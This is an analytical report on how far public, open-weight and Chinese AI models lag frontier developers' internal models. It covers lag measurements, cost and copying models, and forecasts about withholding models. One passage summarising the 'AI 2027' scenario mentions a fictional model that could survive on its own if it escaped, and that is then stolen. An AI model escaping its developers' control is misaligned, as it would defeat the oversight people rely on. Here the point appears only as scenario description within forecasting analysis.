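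The leading AI developers have kept many of their methods secret for years and are still ahead, which supports the critics. But these companies have also sold their models, so if one makes a bad technical decision, its customers notice that a rival's model is better, even if its managers don't want to believe it. A developer that kept its best models for internal use would lose this check, so Kantrowitz's argument applies to it better than to an ordinary company with trade secrets. It could still find some of its mistakes by testing its models on problems with known answers, but it would have more trouble judging how well they did work that has no clear right answer.

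### What access to Mythos Preview did for its users

Project Glasswing allows a more direct test with a frontier model. Through this program, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 American organizations that had the model, including Anthropic, with technology firms in China and Russia. Before Glasswing began, Anthropic had denied all its models to companies controlled from either country. The excluded firms could still use other AI, but Mythos Preview was much better at cybersecurity work. On one test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, it scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for the best model from another American developer.

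Software companies use a common international system to publish the flaws they find, usually naming whoever found them. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the excluded firms, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer to fix the flaws that people reported.

Attackers didn't seem to benefit from the additional disclosures. The share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws, while the number exploited didn't change. The study therefore doesn't show that these firms' customers suffered fewer attacks, and it can't show whether they installed the fixes.

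Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software makers for the program, and they might have been about to find more flaws anyway. The timing makes this less likely, because the firms' disclosures fluctuated around their 2025 average until early 2026 and nearly doubled in March, when the launch partners were already using the model. Chinese firms publish flaws under different rules, but Mosk found no sign that they became more secretive after the launch. Large firms outside China provided another comparison, but only through May, because the program expanded in June.

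All of this evidence measures how much a model helps people check software, and doesn't directly measure how fast anyone builds better models. Finding flaws also suits AI unusually well, because a firm can run many copies of a model on different parts of its code and immediately test whether a suspected flaw is real. An AI researcher may need days on thousands of chips to find out whether a promising idea works.

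One of Mosk's results does bear on research. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, couldn't use Mythos Preview. Those who had worked only on the code of firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as active as before but had moved to code where they weren't competing with the model.

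### What carries over to AI research

These studies support the view that exclusion hurts followers. The estimated losses from the First World War, 33% and 55%, are close to the AI Futures Project's forecast that Chinese developers would progress at a third to two thirds of the American speed without new American models. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the wartime estimates count scientific papers and the forecast concerns AI capabilities. Williams's estimate of 20% to 30% is lower, perhaps because geneticists who avoided Celera's genes had plenty of others to study.

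This evidence doesn't show that the leader would slow down, because that depends on how much it learns from the people it excludes. Suppose a restriction reduces outsiders' follow-on work by 20% to 30%, and the leader makes its software progress 12% faster by giving its researchers the chips that had served customers. For the loss to cancel the gain, outsiders would have to supply between 36% and 54% of the leader's new methods. They probably supply much less.

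The leader may also be able to do the outsiders' work itself. Celera could have avoided negotiating licenses by developing every test and drug in-house, but, as Williams points out, its scientists didn't know how to develop them all. There were too few of them, and they knew too little about most diseases. A developer whose models can do research can set thousands of copies to work on whatever outsiders would have tried. As AI takes over more of the research, losing outsiders should slow a leader less.

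This reasoning applies better to the amount of research than to its variety. When DuPont's mice became easier to get, the new work came mostly from people who hadn't used them before and who took the research in new directions. Thousands of copies of one model, working for one company, may have much the same ideas. That hardly matters if progress mainly requires trying many variations on known methods, but excluding outsiders could still slow progress considerably if it requires a new approach that nobody at the company has thought of.

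Outsiders' ideas might also become less relevant to what the leader needs. The independent researchers in Mosk's study moved to code that Mythos Preview hadn't reached, and AI researchers without a frontier model might likewise choose problems the leaders neglect. Some of those problems could be important, such as how to train a good model on few chips.

AI differs from all of these cases because it needs so much computing power. Anyone can copy a gene sequence at almost no cost, and a laboratory can breed more mice for everyone who wants them. Every additional user of a closed frontier model takes up chips that the developer's researchers may want. Opening access to genes and mice helped outsiders without slowing down the people who already had them, but opening access to a frontier model can help outsiders and also slow down its developer.

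Outsiders also need chips of their own to build on what they learn. If Anthropic published everything it knows about training Claude, a university still couldn't afford to follow the instructions. Similarly, Bell's competitors could use the telephone patents for free but couldn't get into the telephone market. But OpenAI and Google could use Anthropic's methods immediately, and large Chinese developers could use many of them. Publishing methods would therefore probably speed up AI mostly through a few rich companies, while newcomers like those who did so much with DuPont's mice would have to work on smaller models.

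## How far public models trail the frontier

People without access to a frontier model often don't know how far behind they are, or even that a better model exists, whereas scientists who couldn't use Celera's genes knew which genes they were missing. Estimates of the lag made in the second half of 2026 range from about three weeks to seven months, partly because some measure how far a developer's public models trail its internal ones, while others measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones or Chinese models trail American ones.

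If a developer such as Anthropic withholds its newest model, its public models fall further behind its internal ones. But open-weight models look closer to the frontier, because most measurements compare them with closed models that the public can use.

### Points, months and catching up

Any of these distances can be expressed in three ways. The capability gap is the difference in index points between two models on the same date. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes these measures because they can differ a lot.

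If the leader improves at a steady speed, the lag is the gap divided by that speed. Suppose the frontier moves at 15 index points a year and then speeds up 1.9-fold, the speedup METR estimated for Anthropic.

| Speed of the frontier | A 5-point gap is a lag of | A 4-month lag is a gap of |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 months | 5 points |
| 28.5 points a year | 2.1 months | 9.5 points |

A given capability gap equals fewer months when the frontier moves faster. If public models stay four months behind throughout the speedup, the capability gap nearly doubles.

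On Gan's 18-month path, capability rises ever faster from 0 to 1, so a follower that stays six months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. At the start, it trails by about 0.06. By Gan's equations, the leader is at 0.29 six months before it reaches 1, so the follower trails by about 0.7 at the end.

Developers improve their models at different speeds, so it isn't obvious which speed to use for converting points into months. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. For most of 2025, then, Anthropic took more months than OpenAI to gain the same number of points. The right speed is the developer's own when measuring the gap between its internal and public models, and the leading developer's when measuring how far open-weight models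 trail the frontier.

The catch-up time also depends on how much the follower has been copying. In the simple model used earlier for distillation, the follower's speed was whatever it could manage alone plus an amount that grew with the gap. Suppose it has been keeping pace with the leader, and could manage a share s of that pace alone. If the leader stops, the follower needs this long:

catch-up time = calendar lag × ln(1/s) / (1 − s)

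Here ln is the natural logarithm. A follower that is four months behind and copies almost nothing catches up in about four months. A follower that could manage only half the leader's pace alone takes 5.5 months, and one that could manage only a third takes 6.6. Followers that rely more on copying take longer because there is less left to copy as they get closer.

Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimates of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. Gan's model fits both only if the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. The formula above gives 80%.

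Catch-up time also depends on computing power. If Gan's follower had as many chips as the leader, it would still be six months behind but would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. If both sides paused but kept adding chips, the gap would stay the same, but after two years the catch-up time would have fallen from 12 months to 5.7. Nobody has measured a catch-up time for frontier AI, because no leader has stopped for long enough.

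### Anthropic's internal and public models

The best public estimate of how far a developer's products trail its internal models comes from a chart in METR's assessment of Anthropic. The chart plots AECI scores for public models at their release dates and for internal models at the dates when most employees could use them. Brinton calculated the average daily gap between the internal and public levels from late February 2026, when an early version of Mythos Preview became available inside the company, to late September, when a model labeled Model 4 did.

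The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 counting the period when Fable 5 was off the market. At the recent trend of about 29 points a year, those gaps equal lags of 2.1 and 2.2 months. The withdrawal lasted 19 days out of about seven months, so it must have widened the gap by roughly 4 or 5 points during those days to raise the average by 0.4 points.

The gap varies around its average, jumping when employees get a new model and shrinking when the public gets one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the internal models on METR's chart share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress. Each internal model and its public counterpart may be versions of the same underlying model. But these weren't necessarily the best internal and public models at the time, so this doesn't contradict Brinton's larger figure.

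Brinton's window is also unusual because it starts when Anthropic's staff got a model that the company then withheld from the public, and it includes the government's June order. An average over 2025 could have been quite different. The result also depends on whether Mythos Preview counts as public once about 200 partner organizations could use it.

The dates on the chart probably understate how early researchers had the models. The people who trained a model could presumably use it before most of their colleagues, and their head start is the one that matters for the pace of research. The chart also leaves out any models that Anthropic withheld, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. The chart covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI's gap could be larger or smaller.

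A general index can also miss the skills that matter most inside the company. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one internal model, Model 2, was 1.5 points ahead on AECI, about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it many general skills. If so, outsiders were much further behind in AI research than the index suggests.

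Newer figures point to a slightly larger gap. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), with charts that include models the company hadn't released. Seth Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that one of these models scored 186.3 on AECI, while Fable 5.2, the best public model, scored 179.4. (He is not the Eli Lifland who estimated the effects of waiting periods.) The gap is therefore 6.9 points, and a commenter on the post, assuming progress of 2 points a month, calculated a lag of about three and a half months.

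The internal models' dates and scores also give a lower limit on the lag that doesn't depend on an assumed speed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), dates the internal models on Kaplan's charts to August, September and November. According to the same commenter, the November model scored 4.5 points more than the September model, which puts the September model at about 181.8, above Fable 5.2. Anthropic had therefore surpassed its best public model by the end of September, more than two months before Kaplan's post.

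The commenter also noted that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, lists a score of 177.1. The 2.3-point difference is a third as large as the gap, and may come from a change in how the index weights its benchmarks. Mixing two indexes would cause a bigger error. Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch AI's public index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Subtracting that from 186.3 would give a gap of 12.3 points, nearly twice the right figure.

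### Open-weight models

Outsiders can run the open-weight models and most of the closed ones, so there are many more measurements of the gap between them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over several years. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a public closed model matched or beat its score.

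| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, November 2026) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 |

On December 3, Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 and Ergo with 323. Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Kimi's lag had grown since November even though the model hadn't become any worse, because a model's calendar lag grows by a day every day until its developer, or another follower, releases something better.

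Unlike the calendar lag, the capability gap can jump overnight. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index and was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February. By November 11, Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, which put Gemini 8 points behind, although Gemini's calendar lag had grown by only 19 days.

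In cybersecurity, open-weight models are further behind. The best of them on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its latest results suggest that this has broadly held, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

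Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open-weight model was 5 points behind the frontier on Epoch's index of general ability, compared with an average gap of 8 points, or about four months. Mozilla also used METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete and estimated a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models have been doubling that length every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can.

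By Mozilla's figures, open-weight models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If closed models stopped improving and open ones kept up that pace, the open ones would close the gap in about 3.1 months, less than the calendar lag. That is probably too optimistic, because open-model developers have been learning from the closed models and would soon have nothing new to learn from them.

It is harder to tell whether the lag has shrunk. Epoch AI put it at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. But the earlier estimate relied on individual benchmarks and training compute, while the later one used Epoch's combined index, so some of the apparent narrowing could come from the change of method. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. They put Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind in 2024, but those days are counted from May of that year, when the series starts, so the real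 lag may have been longer.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They test each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time, because they think it is a mistake to use one set throughout. In each era, a leading developer jumps ahead and others then work out what it did. In each new era, open-weight models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that started the era.

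Followers can be getting faster even if Raschka's lags don't shrink. Cloutier and colleagues measure how quickly followers match the model that opened an era, which is a fixed target. Raschka measures the distance to a frontier that keeps moving, so faster followers stay equally far behind if the leaders speed up as much.

### Why the figures disagree

The measured lag depends heavily on the benchmark, even for a single model. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on November 4. AISI found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 on June 9, 148 days before Kimi's weights came out. The longer lag in cybersecurity fits the suggestion that followers struggle to copy skills that the public versions of closed models refuse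 to show.

The closed model in AISI's comparison was also available only to vetted organizations, while the public had Fable 5 with its safeguards. An open-weight model, especially since users can remove its safeguards, can therefore be months behind the best closed model at hacking and still give an ordinary user more help with hacking than any closed model on sale.

Developers can also raise a model's scores by tuning it to the benchmarks, and a little tuning can change the lag a lot. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 14 points more than Ergo. If Moonshot had gained those points through tuning that doesn't help with real work, Kimi's true lag on December 3 would have been 177 days instead of 93. A 4% difference in score nearly doubles the lag because closed models' scores rise in jumps. Anthropic reached Ergo's level with Fable 5 in June, but no public model reached Kimi's level until Fable 5.1 on September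 1.

These jumps also make the lags look shorter than they would on a smooth line. A model that barely beats Fable 5 counts as equal to Fable 5.1, although the frontier probably passed that model's level between the two releases.

Researchers also have to decide which dates to compare. Moonshot let customers use Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't release the weights until November. The November date is better for measuring when a capability can no longer be taken back. October is better for comparing the developers' abilities, and on that basis Kimi was between one and two months behind Fable 5.1.

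The best comparison would use the dates when models finished training, but developers seldom publish these. Release dates are misleading if one side waits longer to release its models. For example, the 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 in June shortens followers' measured lag behind it by 13 days in any comparison of public models, without making them any better at building models.

Measuring pretraining loss would avoid some of these problems. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so it shows how good a developer's basic training is before the model becomes a product. OpenAI published its own loss curve in November, including a model it hadn't released, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. But Kaplan stresses that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ a lot in what they can do. A reader of Kaplan's chart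 concluded that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run, in which case loss would show no gap between them.

Even when the public can use a frontier model, its safeguards can make it hard to score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of Fable 5. On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 got 93% right and came second. When the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, it got 56% and fell to 94th place. On a benchmark for agents, it passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, compared with 17.6% of those its safeguards redirected to the older Opus 4.8.

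The higher score is closer to what the underlying model can do, and the lower one is closer to what a customer gets. According to Mozilla, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers get them, including any switch to a weaker model. This method suits a buyer comparing products, but it makes open-weight developers look closer to Anthropic and OpenAI than they are.

### China and the United States

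Many published figures for China's lag measure the lag of open-weight models. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, for example, presents Mozilla's comparison as one between Chinese and American models. Treating the two as equivalent works fairly well at the moment, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But it would miss a better Chinese model whose developer did not release the weights.

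Among open-weight models, America trails China instead of leading it. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi, which is the difference between their lags behind the frontier. Anthropic took that long to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and Amazon may not need as long to match Moonshot. Ergo came out only 27 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released.

The American lead can also look different in months than in points. SCSP's reading of Epoch's index put it at about 9 points in November 2025. That is a little over seven months if scores rise 15 points a year, but four and a half months if they rise 24 points a year, the rate implied by Epoch's average of 8 points for four months.

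The American lead is longer when internal models are counted. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the public frontier on December 3. If Anthropic's staff had a model of that level about two months before the public did, as Brinton's average suggests, Kimi was about five months behind Anthropic's internal frontier. This is within the AI Futures Project's estimate that China is four to eight months behind, though a little below Wang's estimate of six to nine.

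Five months probably overstates the gap between the developers, because Moonshot also had its model before releasing it. A fair comparison would compare each side's best internal model, but no Chinese developer has published a chart like METR's or Kaplan's. If Chinese developers keep their models as long before release as Anthropic does, the delays cancel out and the lag is back to about three months.

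The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, which is longer than any of these lags.

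## How forecasters predict the lag and what restriction does to it

A measured lag shows how far behind a follower is today, but not how far behind it would be after a year without the leader's models. To predict that, forecasters have to decide what keeps followers behind. Some start from the cost of training a model, and others from how much followers copy from leaders. Forecasters also predict what the leaders will do, since the public's lag depends on whether leaders still want to sell their best models.

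### Falling training costs

The cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) examine how such falls in cost affect who can build which models, and when.

Costs fall for two reasons. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Better algorithms also halved the computation needed for the ImageNet result about every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost every six and a half months, which is close to how fast it fell between 2017 and 2021.

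Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the most money reach levels nobody has reached before.

They illustrate this with a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and a small group or individual. They don't give amounts, so suppose the three can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on a model, and that some new capability would cost $2 billion today.

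| Developer | Budget for one model | Can afford the capability after |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $1 billion | 6.5 months |
| Company | $100 million | 28 months |
| Small group | $1 million | 6 years |

The capability spreads to all three, but the large investor stays ahead. By the time the company can afford the capability, the investor's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $20 billion at the start. Falling costs help both of them equally, so the company's lag stays the same:

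calendar lag = time in which costs halve × log₂(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget)

For a tenfold difference in budgets, the lag is 22 months.

This result depends on simplifying assumptions that Pilz and colleagues later relax. One is that budgets stay constant, whereas large investors had been doubling their spending on training about every two years. If the company's budget doesn't grow, it needs 22 months to reproduce what the leader can do today, but 25 months to reproduce what the leader can do a year from now.

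Another assumption is that everyone benefits from better algorithms. OpenAI published its methods for GPT-2 but almost nothing about those for GPT-4. A follower that got cheaper chips but no better algorithms would need more than six and a half years to make up a tenfold difference in budgets. Real followers find some algorithms themselves and learn others from published papers or new employees, so they should need much less time. Still, keeping methods secret could lengthen the lag a lot.

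The example also assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Normally they can also buy access to someone else's model, download open weights or steal a model. Withholding a model from customers makes the assumption more realistic, because customers then have to wait until another developer can afford to train a similar model and is willing to sell it. But the restriction doesn't change how soon that developer can afford to train one, unless the developer was also learning from the withheld model.

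Followers catch up when better performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better. Similarly, a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even when the leader has a much better one. The leader might use its better model for defense, but Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work well in biology. Restricting access to such a model therefore delays the danger until others can train one.

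The calculation overestimates China's lag. Parrack estimated that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which implies a lag of about 12 months if budgets differ by the same factor. But the best Chinese model is only about three months behind the best public American one, and perhaps five months behind Anthropic's internal models. Anthropic likewise says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. One likely explanation is that costs may be falling faster for language models than they did for image recognition. If they fell twice as fast, the predicted lag would be six months. The other likely explanation is that Chinese developers copy.

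### Followers that copy

The simple model of copying used earlier, which Gan uses in a more detailed form, also predicts where the gap will settle. Let v be the leader's speed, a the speed of the follower's own research, and d the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month (the earlier k). Then:

monthly change in the gap = v − a − d × gap

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero:

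settled gap = (v − a) ÷ d

Suppose the leader gains 1 unit of capability a month, the follower would gain 0.8 alone, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 0.2 ÷ 0.1, or 2 units, which puts the follower two months behind. If an access restriction halves the fraction closed by copying to 0.05 a month, the gap eventually doubles to 4 units and the lag to four months, while the leader still gains 1 unit a month.

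The follower slows only temporarily. Once the gap reaches 4 units, copying adds 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units a month, as much as before the restriction, and the follower again gains 1 unit a month. By then, a lasting restriction has delayed it by two months. The gap would keep growing, by 0.2 units a month, only if copying stopped completely.

The gap also widens slowly. It would be 2.9 units after a year and 3.4 after two years. After nine weeks, which is how long Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and anything comparable from the public, it would be only 2.2. A short restriction on customers can therefore keep a model from the public while hardly changing how far behind other developers are.

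### When the leader's speed changes too

The leader's speed stays the same in this example because the model takes the leader's computing power as given. Gan acknowledges that slowing development can change how much developers invest. A restriction on sales can also change investment, and it can free chips for research. It can change the follower's speed too, such as by taking away an AI model that its researchers used as an assistant. Small changes in either speed matter because the gap depends on the difference between two similar speeds.

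| What else happens when copying halves | Leader's speed | Follower's own speed | Settled gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 months |
| The leader moves its customers' chips to research | 1.08 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 months |
| The leader loses revenue and slows down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.2 months |
| The follower loses a research assistant | 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 6 months |
| The follower invests more in its own research | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 months |

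The speed of 1.08 comes from the earlier estimate that moving customers' chips to research would make software progress 12% faster, and so overall progress about 8% faster. The other changes are only illustrations. In the third row, both developers slow down by a tenth but the gap is the same as before the restriction, so measuring only the gap would miss the slowdown.

The lag could change more if AI speeds up the leader's research and the leader keeps that AI to itself. Suppose copying still closes a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader's speed doubles to 2 and the follower's own speed stays at 0.8, the lag grows from two months to six. If the follower's speed doubles too, the lag stays at two months, although the gap in capability doubles. So AI research assistants lengthen the lag only if they speed up the leader by a larger factor than the follower, which is more likely when the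 leader doesn't sell them.

The lag in this model can't exceed 1 ÷ d, or 10 months here, however fast the leader goes, because a larger gap gives the follower more to copy. That limit is probably too low, because a follower can't copy work it never sees and may not have enough chips to use the rest.

### How much do real followers copy?

Nobody has measured the monthly fraction. Gan chose 10.6% to fit a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. As calculated earlier, this means that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from copying. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. All three leads are within the AI Futures Project's range, so we can't infer much from these estimates about what would happen to a follower that couldn't copy.

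The 12-month catch-up time may also be too long. To match it, the follower in Gan's model has to do its own research as slowly as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading Chinese laboratory has about 29% of its American counterpart's computing power. In Gan's model, that much would let the follower do its own research at about half the leader's speed. It would then take 6 to 7.6 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, even if it started six months behind. Chinese developers may use their chips less productively than American developers do, but the difference would have to be very large to explain a 12-month catch-up time.

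Gan also calculates what would happen if the leader stopped just as a policy took effect. Halving the fraction that the follower copies would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as a restriction on chips might, would lengthen it to 13.5 months. These effects are modest because the gap has no time to widen before the leader stops. In the constant-speed example, a restriction on copying that had been in place for years would double both the gap and the catch-up time.

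### Will developers keep their best models to themselves?

The cost and copying models predict how far behind other developers will be. The public could be further behind than those developers if every leading developer kept its best AI models for internal use. Patel predicts that incentives will lead them to do this, because they will lose more and gain less by releasing a model.

Preparing a release takes effort away from research. Patel also sees a political risk. He thinks AI is probably a year or two away from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. Each release could then threaten another group of workers, and a developer might fear a backlash that it could avoid by using the model only for its own research. Releasing models also becomes less worthwhile for a developer that expects to build superintelligence, because it would earn far more by getting there first than by selling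 a little more of its current models.

Patel expects the lag to grow and progress to speed up, both of which would widen the capability gap. If the lag and the speed both doubled, the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models would grow from about 5 index points to about 20. The gap of 6.9 points in early December is only weak evidence that the widening has begun, because it is a single reading.

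Before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, AI researchers were already divided on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former employees of frontier AI companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer to this question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company or the government.

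The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten researchers mentioned limited computing power. One of them argued that "$100,000 in compute resources might be worth $1,000,000" in researchers' salaries, so a developer would gain more from running the model itself than from selling access. Six mentioned security or the danger that others would copy the model.

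On the other side, ten researchers pointed to financial pressure. A startup founder said companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that investors want growing revenue. Four thought customers in other fields would find valuable uses that an AI company couldn't find by itself. Others expected leaks, or said companies like to boast about what they have built.

Financial pressure is probably the strongest of these arguments. But customers mostly compare public models with one another, so the pressure is weaker if the leading developers all hold back equally. It grows when one of them, or a follower like Moonshot, starts selling a better model.

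Leaks and boasting help the public less. When OpenAI and Anthropic published charts of unreleased models, the lag became easier to measure but no shorter, because nobody outside the companies could use those models.

Seven researchers expected the government to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves, and one predicted that the FBI would raid them. The US interventions of June 2026 instead reduced public access.

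A researcher in the study described a middle course, in which a company trains a large model, keeps it, and sells smaller models trained on its answers. This is closer to what has happened than complete secrecy or openness. Anthropic sells models good enough to help with AI research and has stronger ones it hasn't released. By the study's broad definition, the four who expected public release have been right so far. The ten who expected secrecy may yet be right about models that can do most of the research alone.

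The exact numbers don't mean much, because Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, partly through their own contacts, and only 25 took part. They also had Claude sort the answers into categories. In their summary, a higher number, 17 of the 25, expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. That is a weaker prediction, since a company can keep more for itself and still sell a lot.

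### Public release in AI Futures' scenarios

The AI Futures Project made more specific predictions in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In late 2025 OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. In early 2026 several of them, including one with an open-weight model, match its best public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a better one, Agent-1. By mid-2026 the leading Chinese company is about six months behind.

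In January 2027, OpenBrain changes its policy and keeps its new model, Agent-2, internal. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms and might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. OpenBrain cites the danger, but it mainly wants to use the model for research. China steals Agent-2 a month later. The public gets nothing comparable until July, when other American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-2's successor.

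In this story, competition forces a release only when rivals get close, so a company with a six-month lead can withhold a model for about six months.

The theft shortens China's lag but doesn't eliminate it. By August 2027 China is only two months behind, compared with six a year earlier. But AI now makes OpenBrain's algorithm research 25 times as fast as it would be without AI, up from 10 times in June. In those two months the company makes as much progress as human researchers alone would make in 20 to 50 months. China's AI makes its research only 10 times as fast, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

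*AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, predicts a smaller lead than the group's earlier scenario did. It doesn't expect the winner of the race to be far ahead, though the winner could be the only one with superintelligent AI for some months. The scenario is mainly a recommendation, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. The group doesn't predict that governments will adopt this plan, but it does predict that the plan would have these effects.

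In the copying model, publishing all research would raise the monthly fraction. If it rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the settled gap would fall from 2 units to 0.5. The plan also calls for limiting the gap between internal and public models sooner, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that supports this part but objects to much of the plan.

### How the forecasts have done

Several forecasts were specific enough to check by early December 2026.

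| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leader in late 2025 | The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart |
| *AI 2027*: China is about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | Kimi K3 was about 3 months behind public models in July, and perhaps 5 behind internal ones |
| *AI 2027*: the leader first withholds a model in January 2027, for about 6 months | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, for 9 weeks |
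| CNAS, 2025: America's lead over China widens as chip controls take hold | The lead was about 9 points in November 2025, and the best open-weight model was 5 points behind in September 2026 |
| Anthropic, June 2026: many other developers have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months | By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three hacking tests |

*AI 2027* was fairly accurate about how far behind China would be. In its scenario, OpenBrain releases a much better model in late 2026, just as others seem to be catching up. Something similar happened in the autumn. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, which each scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Within weeks Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which was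 about three months ahead of Kimi by Raschka's measure.

The scenario was less accurate about when and why a developer would start to withhold models. In the scenario, Agent-2 triples the speed of research on algorithms. Mythos Preview made software progress only about 1.27 times as fast, based on Greenblatt's guess about how much it helped Anthropic's staff. Anthropic withheld it because it was so good at hacking, a skill that became dangerous well before AI could take over research. The public got a comparable model much sooner than in the scenario, once Anthropic had safeguards it trusted.

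Anthropic also had more to lose by holding back than OpenBrain did. In the scenario, OpenBrain has $35 billion in revenue for all of 2026, while Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months. This may be one reason Anthropic didn't wait for a rival to catch up before selling Fable 5.

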